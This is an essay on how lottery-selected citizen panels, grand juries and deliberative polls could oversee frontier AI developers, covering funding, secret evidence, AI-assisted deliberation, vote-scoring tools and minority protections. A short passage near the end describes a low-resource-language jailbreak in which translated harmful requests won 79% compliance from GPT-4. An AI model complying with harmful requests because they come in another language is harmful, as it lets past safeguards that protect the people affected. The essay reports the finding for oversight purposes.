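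Because the panel met over two years, it could comment on successive plans without starting over each time. It advised planners while they were still drafting, when changes are easy to make, but this also makes its influence hard to measure. A published plan might reflect the panel's advice, the planners' original intention or a housing developer's comment.

### How panels come to an end

The NICE and Toronto panels no longer meet. NICE's Council held its last meetings in the mid-2010s, and NICE now gathers new groups for particular questions under the name NICE Listens. Toronto's panel ended after its second term. Jennifer Keesmaat, the chief planner who had championed it, had left her post in 2017. No law required either organisation to recruit new members, so each panel depended on managers' continued support.

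Madrid's City Observatory ended for more openly political reasons. A left-wing city government set it up in early 2019, with 49 residents chosen by lottery. The left lost power in the election that May, and the new majority soon replaced the citizens with politicians and officials. The Observatory had barely started work and had few defenders outside the party that created it.

Ostbelgien's dialogue had a better start, because all the parties helped to shape it and parliament made it compulsory by decree. Even so, a future majority could repeal that decree. A panel set up by a frontier developer would be even easier to abolish, especially if it had just delayed a profitable model. The developer could also keep the panel but stop giving it important questions, which would attract less criticism than abolishing it.

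### California's civil grand juries

California comes closest of these places to giving rotating citizens the power to investigate. Every county must summon a grand jury at least once a year, and most of these juries now mainly examine local government. A jury normally has 19 members, or 23 in Los Angeles County, and serves for one year. The judge may keep up to ten willing members for a second year, which preserves some experience.

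State law gives jurors free access to the county's public records and prisons. They can examine the accounts of county departments, cities and special districts, such as those that run water supplies or fire services. They can also ask a judge to issue subpoenas, and can hire experts if the court approves. At least 12 of the 19 jurors must agree to a report, and they must have documented evidence for every problem it describes. If that evidence comes from an interview, at least two jurors must have attended. An AI panel could easily copy this protection against private deals.

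The law also says exactly how officials have to respond. Elected county officials have 60 days, and the governing bodies of public agencies have 90. They must state whether they agree with each finding and choose one of four answers to each recommendation:

- they have carried it out;
- they will carry it out, by a stated time;
- they need to study it further, for no more than six months;
- they will not carry it out, for reasons they must give.

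These answers give officials less room to be vague than Ostbelgien's general duty to justify a refusal does. But officials only have to respond, and they may not do what they promise. The jury that obtained the promise has usually left by the deadline, and the next one may prefer a new subject. Some juries publish reviews of earlier promises, but counting the fulfilled ones doesn't show whether the jury caused the change or whether services improved.

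In 2022 Santa Clara County's grand jury examined how city councillors had dealt with the San Francisco 49ers, a football club that plays in a publicly owned stadium. Before the report was published, Councillor Anthony Becker leaked it to the club's spokesman, and he later lied about the leak under oath. A trial jury convicted him in December 2024. The grand jury had no general power to oversee the club and could investigate only because a public body was involved.

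Membership is the weakest part of the system. In most counties, people apply or a judge nominates them, judges interview the candidates, and the court draws lots only among those who remain. The work can take several days of the working week, and the state minimum payment has long been $15 a day. Few people with an ordinary job or small children can serve on those terms. Critics have complained for decades that jurors are older, whiter and better off than the counties they serve. A stratified lottery and a proper salary would help, but judges would also have to give up most of their discretion over who serves.

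The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that lottery panels are more useful for checking powerful people than for making policy. California's juries fit this idea better than Paris's assembly. Jurors often don't need to agree on the best policy to tell whether an official broke a clear rule. A panel overseeing AI could likewise check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework.

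### Taking these powers to a frontier developer

The table shows where each body gets its authority and what response it can demand.

| Body | Members | Usual term | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council | 24 | Originally 18 months | Decree | Parliament must justify refusals |
| Paris Citizens' Assembly | 100 | About a year | City council decision | Council votes on a citizens' bill |
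| Brussels climate assembly | About 100 | One cycle | Regional government decision | Government responds to recommendations |
| NICE Citizens Council (ended) | 30 | Up to three years | NICE's own decision | No legal duty |
| Toronto Planning Review Panel (ended) | 28, then 32 | Two years | City planners' decision | No legal duty |
| California civil grand jury | Usually 19 | One year | State constitution and law | Officials respond within 60 or 90 days |

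A developer could adopt many of these procedures now. It could let one group of citizens set the questions and another answer them, as in Ostbelgien. It could limit its replies to the four answers that California permits and publish them with dates. It could involve citizens while a safety framework is still in draft, as Toronto's planners did with their guidelines.

The panels' powers are harder to transfer to AI oversight. These bodies oversee public authorities, whose records often belong to the public and whose leaders are mostly elected or answer to elected officials. An AI developer's test results are trade secrets, and some would be dangerous to publish. If a developer withheld a report showing that a model could break into hospital networks, an ordinary citizen panel would have no judge to ask for a subpoena and might not even know the report existed.

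A contract could give the panel a right to see such reports, and a court could enforce it if the developer could not cancel the contract at will. Legislation would be stronger, because it could cover all developers and impose penalties for hiding evidence. A more modest start would be a statewide citizen panel in California that examines how officials handle the incident reports large developers already have to send them. Like the jury in Santa Clara, it would see developers mainly through their dealings with government. It could find out whether officials had ignored a warning, but would find it harder to discover one that a developer never sent.

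## Learning, expert advice and independence from the organisers

Members of a panel that can demand a developer's test reports also have to understand them. They start with no special knowledge of AI, and they learn from papers and witnesses that somebody else usually picks. Suppose a 24-seat panel has to advise on a new model that speeds up drug research but might also help someone make a pathogen. Someone could push the panel's advice in their own direction at every stage of its work.

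| Stage | Who could steer it | How | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The company or ministry that asks it | Asks how to release the model, not whether to | Members can reword the question |
| Briefing papers | The secretariat and the experts who write them | Leave out a failed test | Supporters and critics of the release check the papers first |
| Witnesses | Whoever draws up the list | Invites five optimists and one critic | Each side names witnesses, and members call more |
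| Small groups | Facilitators and confident members | Move on when an awkward point comes up | Facilitators change tables, and members can replace them |
| Drafting | The staff or software that writes the text | Turns "must" into "should consider" | Members approve every change and publish earlier drafts |
| Vote | Whoever words the options | Ties an unpopular measure to a popular one | Members vote on each measure separately |

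The early stages probably need the most protection. In 2003 the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported on a 12-person Australian citizens' jury that considered a disputed road through rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they took in information than during the formal discussion that followed.

A South Korean deliberative poll in 2017 showed something similar on a larger scale. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced papers, lets them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. This one asked whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among members who had taken a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026).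 These percentages exclude undecided members, who made up about a third of the panel at the start and may have gained more from the discussion.

Organisers often ask outsiders to check the briefing papers. Academics and non-profits vetted those for a November 2025 forum on AI agents for balance and accuracy, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. Using the same people for both tasks saves effort, but if they don't notice that the papers omit an argument, their answers might omit it too.

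Briefing papers also have to be readable. Kyi and colleagues recommend giving concrete examples before general principles and limiting how much new material members see at once. A panel could start with one test, such as asking the model to plan a laboratory procedure, before reading about biological risk in general.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Deciding whether to release an advanced AI model takes both technical knowledge and what Dahl called moral knowledge. Critics doubt that a few weeks or months of briefing can prepare a shop assistant to judge such a model. They are right about the technical part, since members will not be able to run the tests or spot a subtle mistake in how someone else ran them.

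Suppose a man-made epidemic would kill a million people, and drugs discovered with the new model would save 100 lives a year. If the model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, it would cause an average of 10 deaths a year. Members don't need technical training to decide whether the drugs justify that risk. They might accept it, or they might refuse because the victims of an epidemic would never have agreed to take it.

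If a second evaluator puts the added chance at 1 in 2,000, which would cause 500 deaths a year on average, the decision depends on which evaluator is right. Members could adopt a rule for such cases, such as acting on the worst estimate that any competent evaluator defends. Choosing a rule is again a question of values, but members would still have to tell a competent evaluator from one who only sounded competent.

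Health authorities often give lay people the first kind of task, as NICE did in England. *Addressing the affordability of cancer drugs* describes five two-day citizen panels that met in four Canadian provinces in 2016 to discuss which trade-offs were acceptable. Some of the members then returned for a sixth, national panel.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review offers better evidence on the second kind, where members have to sort good claims from bad ones. A panel of 20 to 24 registered voters spends four or five days on an upcoming ballot measure. Members question neutral experts and campaigners from both sides. They then write a one-page summary of the key facts and the best arguments for and against, which the state mails to every registered voter.

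*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combines experiments on 13 of these reviews, held in five states between 2010 and 2018. A random selection of the 10,872 voters in the experiments saw the page, and all of them answered true-or-false questions about the proposal. Those who saw the page answered correctly more often. The paper puts the gain at about 10 percentage points, although it also reports scores of 44% without the page and about 60% with it, which is a larger gap. In the reviews that allowed the comparison, people who read only the citizens' page scored 50%, compared with 44% for those who read only the official voter guide.

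The gains were uneven. Readers of the page from the first review, on prison sentences, learned nothing measurable. Of the 69 questions with enough answers to analyse separately, 21 showed a clear gain after a correction for the number of tests, and none showed a clear loss. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) found that people without a college education gained as much as graduates.

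These experiments measured what voters learned from the page, not what the panel learned. The questions came from claims on the page, so they could not show whether the panel had missed an important fact. Still, small groups of ordinary people listened to rival campaigners and produced a page that informed other voters better than the officials' guide did. The subjects included casinos, marijuana and housing, on which anyone can look up what happened elsewhere. No such record exists for a new AI model, and its developer holds most of the evidence.

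Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* reports a Norwegian experiment closer to the subject. Some of the 207 participants, recruited through the national population register, spent five hours online discussing the use of AI in public services, while others discussed carbon capture. The AI group reported a larger increase in their knowledge of AI and became more favourable to its use in decisions such as parole. But people are poor judges of how much they know, and the change in attitude could have come from better understanding or from papers that made AI look good. A proper knowledge test would show whether they had learned, but not why their attitudes changed.

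### What discussion changes

Panel members could also agree because they conform to each other, and averages cannot show whether they conformed or were persuaded. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether discussion changes people's positions relative to one another.

To measure whether discussion changes the order of participants' ratings, researchers take every pair of participants and check whether the one who rated a proposal higher before the discussion still rates it higher afterwards. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs reverse it, a simple version of the measure, Kendall's τ, is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*). For example, four people make six pairs, so if five pairs keep their order and one reverses, τ is 4/6, or 0.67. If everyone's rating moves two points in the same direction, τ is 1 because their order is unchanged.

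Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online deliberative polls that Meta held with Stanford, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. Participants had a lower τ than a control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so they did not simply drift in the same direction. Their views moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others, whereas the control group's views consistently converged.

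However, careless answers in the second survey would also lower τ. The control group received no briefing papers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of talking from that of reading.

In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, the researchers had AI systems rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Groups moved towards whichever side received more support in the discussion, and moved further when speakers gave reasons or examples. New information had no comparable effect. Speakers may only have been voicing what their group already thought, since nobody assigned arguments to groups at random. But facilitators can easily ask members to explain their reasons, which would also help the panel defend its conclusions later.

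### Checking the organisers

Citizens' assemblies sometimes defy the people who set them up. In 2016 a jury of more than 300 South Australians considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission had recommended pursuing the idea, and the state premier was keen on it. Two-thirds of the jurors rejected it, partly because they distrusted the economic forecasts.

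The French climate convention is a more mixed case. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed its 150 members, concluded in 2022 that the organising bodies contributed a lot to the proposals but left members free to choose. For example, the members voted down a proposal for a 28-hour working week.

In both cases, members could see what they were rejecting. An omission, such as a failed safety test that no witness mentions, is much harder to notice. Ostbelgien's members noticed that a facilitator was steering the discussion, but they would have had more trouble telling that the secretariat had never invited a particular expert.

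Hearing witnesses from opposing sides is the best protection against this. The developer could argue for release, and a second team could argue against it with equal time and access to the same test results. The opposing team would need a salary, because few critics can spend weeks reading test logs unpaid. But equal time can make a fringe view look as credible as a well-supported one, so members should also hear from a neutral specialist who can tell them how many people in the field share each view.

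A mixed steering group could approve the papers and the witness list. It might include a developer's employee, a critic of the company, an independent scientist and several former panel members, with no side in the majority. Such a group can become too cautious, because a paper that everyone has to approve may lose its most useful criticism. Letting each member attach a dissenting note would help.

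Panel members also need the right to call their own witnesses. This right is of little use on the first day, when they don't yet know whom to call. If the panel leaves a third of its witness time unfilled until members have heard the opening evidence, they can use that time to follow up on whatever seemed weak.

### Who pays

Meta's deliberative polls were the first that a private company had initiated to collect views relevant to its own products, according to Democracy Technologies, although Stanford ran them. This arrangement is reasonable for advice about a chatbot, because the company loses little if it dislikes the answer. A panel that can delay a model worth billions of dollars is in a weaker position if the developer also pays its staff. Staff who know that next year's budget depends on the company may become careful not to displease it, even if it never threatens them.

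Oregon's reviews relied on private funding, while a Massachusetts bill would have paid for similar ones from the state budget, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Public funding removes the developer's influence, but a hostile legislature can withhold the money. Landemore wants public funding for the citizens' assemblies in her global plan.

Companies can also pay without controlling the money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its funding from compulsory fees on the firms it regulates. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, which kept the company from cutting the board's pay after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta still decided whether to refill the trust. It would be safer to require every large developer by law to pay a fixed fee several years in advance. The panel should then use that money to hire its own secretariat,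 experts and facilitators.

Lobbyists could approach members directly. The panel could ban private meetings with developers and publish a log of every contact. Keeping members' names secret would protect them better, but then journalists could not check whether any of them had ties to a developer. One compromise is to publish each member's name when their term ends.

### Secret and dangerous evidence

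Some of the evidence about an advanced model is commercially valuable, and some would help an attacker. American courts deal with a similar problem when evidence is classified, and they do not require jurors to have a security clearance. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal trial can replace a secret document with a summary or an agreed statement of facts, as long as the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

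A panel on AI could hold sealed hearings, in which all members read the evidence in a guarded room and leave their phones and notes behind. Everyone who votes would then have seen the same material, but the public would not get the full reasons for the decision. The risk of a leak also rises with the number of members. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 24 does is about 21%.

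Alternatively, three members drawn by lot could go through security vetting and read the evidence for the rest. This lowers the chance of a leak to about 3%, but the other 21 members have to trust the delegates' account of what they saw. The government that does the vetting could also reject awkward delegates, and vetting could take up months of an 18-month term. Britain's special advocates, the lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone excluded from a hearing, generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission once they have read the evidence. A delegate might similarly know that a safety claim was false and be unable to explain why.

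The most open method is to have independent evaluators write a summary that states how sure they are of the result but leaves out how to repeat the test. The panel could publish most of this summary. However, members and the public would both depend on whoever writes it, so the developer should not choose or pay that person.

These methods work best together. Two evaluators could write separate summaries, and the vetted delegates could compare a few passages with the original results. The panel would hold a sealed hearing only if the summaries differed on something important. Someone outside the company also has to decide what counts as dangerous, because the company could call results dangerous when they are merely embarrassing. Evidence kept secret for commercial reasons could become public after a fixed period, such as two years.

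### AI as an assistant

AI could speed up the drafting stage. The best-known tool is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which researchers mainly at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it finds common ground:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
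2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, judging by that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or the top few for members to rank themselves.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

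One round took about 15 minutes per question. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

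The system's designer has to choose how it combines members' preferences. Suppose four members of a five-person panel rate statement X at 6 out of 7 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement Y at 4. A rule that favours the highest average picks X, 5 against 4, while a rule that favours the least satisfied member picks Y. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tested both rules. A panel should choose the rule itself, because the rule determines how much one strong objection counts.

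*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which discussion does not have to be steered towards agreement. An AI panel that seeks a statement everyone can accept may end up agreeing only that developers should take biological risks seriously. The panel would do better to use a consensus tool to find where members agree, and to write the disputed parts itself.

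Although the tool is fast, members still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. Most of the people who tested and evaluated the Habermas Machine also work for a company whose models the panel might have to judge.

Replacing facilitators with software has produced mixed results. In a trial in the London borough of Camden, 41 residents chosen by lottery discussed social care over three online sessions. Trained facilitators led some of the conversations, and in others the software prompted people who had not spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some of the groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first but got better with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had a chance to share their ideas in these sessions, but some quiet people still hardly spoke. Demos helps to run the trial,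 so its report is not independent. Software could save a lot of money in a consultation with thousands of participants, but a panel of 24 needs only three or four facilitators and has little reason to do without them.

Using AI could also put people off joining. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,850 people. They were less interested in a discussion, and expected it to be worse, when AI rather than a human ran part of it. People who saw AI as risky reacted most strongly. If they stayed away from a panel on AI, the panel would lose the members most likely to question a release.

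Organisers also cannot replace the members with simulated ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built 498 AI agents from the survey records of people in the Korean nuclear poll. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

### AI as a persuader

An AI assistant may influence members even if nobody intends it to. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a system that helped people think through an issue before discussing it in groups. Of those who used it, 30.1% changed their rating of a policy, compared with 17.4% of the control group. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in both conditions. The paper interprets this as a sign that the AI made people reconsider sooner without steering them. However, an average over several policies could hide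 the AI shifting opinions in one direction on some policies and in the opposite direction on others.

In experiments, AI systems have matched or outdone humans at persuading people. A developer could use such a system to send each panel member an argument tailored to that person's worries. The panel offers some protection because members also hear from opponents and discuss what they have been told with each other, unlike people in a one-to-one conversation with an AI.

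Not all influence is harmful, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests a way to tell the difference by comparing how conversations with AI models and deliberative polls shift people's views. If a model moves people in the direction they would move after reading balanced papers and talking to each other, its influence is easier to defend. But this comparison needs a completed poll on the same question, and no such poll will exist for a model that hasn't been released.

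This influence is most likely to reach members through chatbots. Members who struggle with a briefing paper will ask a chatbot to explain it, and the chatbot may come from the company whose model they are judging. Courts tell jurors not to do their own research, but a panel could hardly enforce such a rule for 18 months. It could give members an assistant that runs on a model from a company the panel does not oversee and keeps a record of its answers. Before the panel uses the assistant, the secretariat could have it summarise invented sets of opinions that include a minority view and check whether the summary includes that view. Landemore notes that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity, so the test should include religious and traditional views as well as disagreements about risk.

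## Protecting minorities inside a panel

A panel can hear balanced evidence and still overlook small minorities. If a group is 1% of the population and a lottery picks 100 members at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. On a panel of 24, the chance of none is 79%.

These figures assume that everyone is equally willing to serve. If people in the group volunteer half as often as others, a panel of 100 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Quotas can help, but only for the few traits that organisers choose. A standing panel can also let small groups take turns, as Kalaycı and Micha propose.

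A minority member who gets a seat may still have little influence. If an assembly of 100 sits at 12 tables, a minority's only member talks to one table and the other 11 don't hear her. She may also stop disagreeing. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but only a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Judging a line is much simpler than judging an AI model, but the result suggests that giving a minority a second seat may help it more than giving it the first.

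### Adding seats

Oversampling gives a group more seats than its share of the population. Australia did this in 2001 for a deliberative poll on reconciliation with its Indigenous peoples, who then made up about 2.5% of the population. *Addressing Power Imbalances in Deliberation* (Obuobi, 2025) explains that the organisers placed randomly selected Indigenous participants in half of the small groups. Those groups showed greater differences in policy positions than the groups without Indigenous members. This suggests that the Indigenous participants' presence changed the discussion, although it doesn't show that the conclusions were better.

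Giving a small group extra seats means that people no longer have equal chances of serving. If a group with 2.5% of the population gets 10 seats out of 100, each person in it is about 4.3 times as likely to serve as anyone else. Their ten votes could also decide a close question. Organisers could count the ten votes as two and a half, but few people would want to sit on a panel where their vote counted as a quarter. It may be better to let the extra members speak without voting, though they would then have no share in the decision.

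Reserved seats guarantee a minority group places on a panel whatever the lottery produces, because only members of the group can fill them. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly on its voting system, with one man and one woman from each of 79 districts. The draw produced no Indigenous members, so the organisers added two. But Indigenous people made up about 4% of the province, so a proportional share would have been six or seven seats. The two also had to represent some 200 First Nations with different languages and interests.

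A fixed number of reserved seats can also limit a minority's representation. New Zealand created four Māori seats in its parliament in 1867 and kept the number at four until the 1990s, even as the Māori population grew. The number now depends on how many voters choose the Māori electoral roll, and there have been seven seats since 2002. An AI panel with reserved seats should tie their number to a figure that can change, such as a census count.

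### Meeting separately first

Giving a minority more seats does not help much if its members have had no chance to work out what they want. Enclave deliberation lets members of a disadvantaged group talk among themselves before or alongside the mixed discussion. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality*, tested it on a plan for a public wireless network in Silicon Valley. The plan mainly aimed to improve economic competitiveness and communication between government agencies, and access for poorer residents was a secondary aim.

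A 2006 panel recruited 12 people from groups that often lacked broadband at home, including people with low incomes, older people, disabled people and rural residents. The members read a briefing paper and met over three weekends. They questioned 11 experts from industry, government and community organisations, then agreed on ten pages of recommendations. A comparison group of 15 similar people answered surveys but did not join the panel.

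The members learned a good deal. Beforehand, none could correctly rank the United States among developed countries for broadband subscriptions. A month afterwards, three-quarters could, while the comparison group had hardly changed. The members also felt somewhat better qualified to take part in local politics and trusted other people more, but most of their other civic attitudes stayed the same.

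Critics of enclaves worry that like-minded people will push each other towards extreme views or hide their doubts to avoid conflict. In this panel, members reported more disagreement as the weekends went on, and by the end all 12 could name an important difference of opinion. They argued longest about who should run the network and whether poorer residents should get it free. Some thought a free service would be worse, or that people would not value it. In the final text, members asked for a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. They also added users' privacy and continuing public involvement, which the organisers had left out.

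This evidence is encouraging, but the study was very small. Assignment to the two groups was not strictly random, and there was no mixed panel for comparison, so the study cannot show that an enclave works better than an ordinary panel. The members also shared a circumstance, poor access to broadband, more than an identity. Karpowitz and colleagues think groups with a strong identity from the outset would be a harder test.

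*Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, describes a Finnish experiment on immigration that randomly assigned some of its 207 participants to groups that shared their views. In 2015 Grönlund and two other colleagues reported that participants opposed to immigration became more accepting of it even when they talked only with each other. The groups had facilitators and rules for discussion, so the result may not apply to an online forum that has neither.

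Enclaves require more work from people who often have less time and who may need practical help to take part. When the British research organisation NatCen held an enclave discussion on housing, it offered places to join the online meetings because some participants had no suitable space at home. An enclave may also have little power. The Silicon Valley group could only advise, and Karpowitz and colleagues warn that more powerful interests may co-opt a disadvantaged group that advises a government for years. The same could happen to an enclave attached to a standing AI panel, especially if a developer paid for it.

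Australia has also tried a parallel Indigenous process on a national scale. In 2016 and 2017, about 1,200 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people took part in regional dialogues on constitutional change, mostly by invitation. Delegates then met at Uluru and called for an Indigenous "Voice" to advise parliament. The process let Indigenous people write their own proposal instead of reacting to someone else's. But the government at the time rejected it. A later government put it to a referendum in 2023, and about 60% of voters said no.

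An enclave therefore needs a clear way to influence the main decision. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) treats it as one stage in a process that also includes mixed discussion and contact with government. The 2001 Australian poll held regional Indigenous discussions first and used them to help write the questions for everyone else. On an AI panel, disabled members could meet before the briefing papers are final and add harms or benefits that the drafts missed.

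### Speaking and dissenting

Facilitators can make the mixed discussion fairer too. Obuobi notes that professionals and graduates often dominate when a panel values only formal argument, so experienced facilitators also encourage stories and personal testimony. A data worker who describes a day spent labelling violent images is giving evidence, even if she does not present it as an argument. But one vivid story can mislead a panel about how common a problem is. The facilitator should ask whether anyone has figures, and should ask the developer the same question when it presents a grateful customer's story.

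The voting rule may affect who speaks. In 2012 Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported an experiment with 94 groups of five people, who had to agree on how to share out money. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share. When the group had to decide unanimously, the gap largely disappeared, probably because the others needed their agreement. A panel of 24 could hardly decide everything unanimously, but its small groups could try to reach unanimous decisions before the full panel votes.

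Members who lose a vote can write a minority report. In 1909 four members of a British royal commission on poor relief, including the social reformer Beatrice Webb, published one that called for the state to prevent poverty instead of punishing it. The government did not adopt their plan, and people who were poor in 1909 gained little from it. But the plan influenced William Beveridge, whose 1942 report helped shape the British welfare state.

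The majority loses little by allowing a minority report, because its decision stands. The report would still be useful on an AI panel, since later members could check whether the harms it predicted had occurred. Beatrice Webb, who led the 1909 minority report on Britain's Poor Laws, was an experienced writer with helpers, but an ordinary panel member would need drafting help from someone who did not work for the majority.

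### Blocking a decision

A supermajority rule gives a minority some power to block decisions. If a panel of 100 needs a two-thirds vote to approve a release, any 34 members can block it, but a group with two seats would still need 32 allies.

Weakening a unanimity rule can deprive a minority of its influence. In 1898 Louisiana stopped requiring unanimous verdicts in serious criminal trials, aiming to make the votes of a few Black jurors irrelevant. Nine of 12 votes were then enough to convict, and later ten, so for more than a century other jurors could outvote the Black members of a jury. The US Supreme Court required unanimity in 2020.

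A drawback of supermajority rules is that they protect whatever happens by default. British Columbia's assembly recommended a voting system that would have helped smaller parties. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed. On an AI panel, a two-thirds requirement would protect people who fear harm from a model if it applied to approving the release, but not if it applied to stopping it. A patient who needs a drug that the model might discover would want the requirement to apply to stopping the release.

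The strongest protection is a veto for a particular group. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, 30 members can demand a vote that passes only with enough support from both unionists and nationalists. This reassures each community that the other cannot outvote it. But a veto that protects one minority can also block a measure that would help another. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and unionists used their veto to stop it. Members who belong to neither community also count for less in such votes.

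Giving more groups a veto also blocks more proposals. If six groups each had a veto and each independently accepted 90% of proposals, only 53% would pass. The economist Hervé Moulin suggested a milder version in 1981, in which a group can strike out a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. With 100 members and 20 options, a group of 20 could remove about four. This works poorly if the panel can only approve or reject a release, and would work better if the options included a delay, a smaller release and a release without certain capabilities.

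Another approach limits the veto to decisions that mainly affect one group. South Australia's nuclear waste jury rejected the plan partly because it lacked Aboriginal consent. The premier then promised that, if the project went ahead, the Aboriginal community concerned could veto a site on its land. The project collapsed before anyone could test the promise. In AI, a similar veto might let the speakers of a small language refuse to have their recordings used in training. A veto over a model's release would be much harder to justify, because the release affects everyone.

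### How Polis scores agreement

Software can give a small group some weight without a formal veto. Polis is an online tool on which people write short statements and vote on each other's, and Anthropic has used it to consult the public about a model constitution. It groups people whose votes are similar and looks for statements that every group tends to support. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains the calculation in *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, Polis adds 1 to the number of agreements with a statement and 2 to the number of votes on it, then divides the first figure by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups to get the statement's score. The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not yet voted on the statement a neutral value of one half.

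Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 72 agree: 73/82 = 0.89 | 4 agree: 5/22 = 0.23 | 76% | 0.20 |
| Statement B | 60 agree: 61/82 = 0.74 | 15 agree: 16/22 = 0.73 | 75% | 0.54 |

A has slightly more supporters overall, but B's score is more than twice as high because most people in both groups support it. If all 20 people in the smaller group opposed a statement, its score could not exceed 0.05, even if everyone else supported it.

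The score can only protect a group that the software has found. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the members of a vulnerable group may not vote alike on most subjects. Suppose the group of 80 includes five disabled people, who all reject a statement. The other 75 support it, as do 19 people in the group of 20. The score is still high, at 0.84. If the five counted as a third group, it would fall to 0.13.

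Remesh, a similar platform, usually lets organisers name the groups beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and uses the lowest approval rate in any of them. A panel overseeing AI could treat its disabled members as one of these groups. But those members would have to disclose their disability, and the organisers would decide whose disagreement counted.

Even the groups Polis does find are somewhat arbitrary. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to identify them. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election in which people could approve of several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval, at 47%, but came 11th out of 12 on the Polis score because of how the software had divided the voters.

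Missing votes make this worse. In the Polis conversations Blair and colleagues studied, participants typically cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When the researchers deleted votes from the French data to imitate this, the Polis rankings became unreliable. When very few votes were left and software chose statements the way Polis does, the rankings tended to come out in reverse order.

One proposed method uses many splits of the participants instead of one. Each statement splits them into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score statement *x*, the method takes the split made by another statement *y*. If *a* is the share of all participants who approve of both, and *b* is the share who approve of *x* but not *y*, the score for that split is 4*ab*. The method then averages the scores over all the splits. This held up much better than a single split when votes were missing.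 However, an organised campaign could make its chosen split count many times in the average by submitting many similar statements.

Methods also differ on what counts as balanced support. With groups of 70 and 30 people, two statements could each have 60 supporters. The first has 42 supporters in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, which is 60% of each. The second has 30 in each, which is everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger. Polis and the 4*ab* formula rank the second statement higher, while Remesh ranks the first higher. Software designers should not make this choice for an AI panel, because it determines how far a minority can outweigh a majority.

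Scoring statements by agreement across groups can also favour bland ones. In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, the statement with the highest Polis score was a prediction that customers would pay more, with no judgement on whether the policy was worth it. Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or a language model could give platitudes less weight, but this would require judging which statements mattered. The score is a good way to find proposals worth discussing, but it is a poor substitute for a vote, partly because it protects any group that votes together. A cluster of AI investors, for example, could block a proposal to pay data workers more.

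### Who counts as a minority in AI decisions

Investors are a minority too, so being few in number does not show that a group needs protection. Karpowitz and colleagues define disempowered groups as those that are hard to organise and bring into policy discussions, and add that a group can be disempowered on one issue but not on others. By that definition, at least four groups have a claim to protection when a panel considers an advanced model.

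**Speakers of small languages** may get weaker safeguards from AI models. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Newer models may do better, but a panel should still ask for results from tests in languages besides English. Enclaves would suit these speakers well, because members could talk among themselves in their own language before joining a discussion that depends on interpreters.

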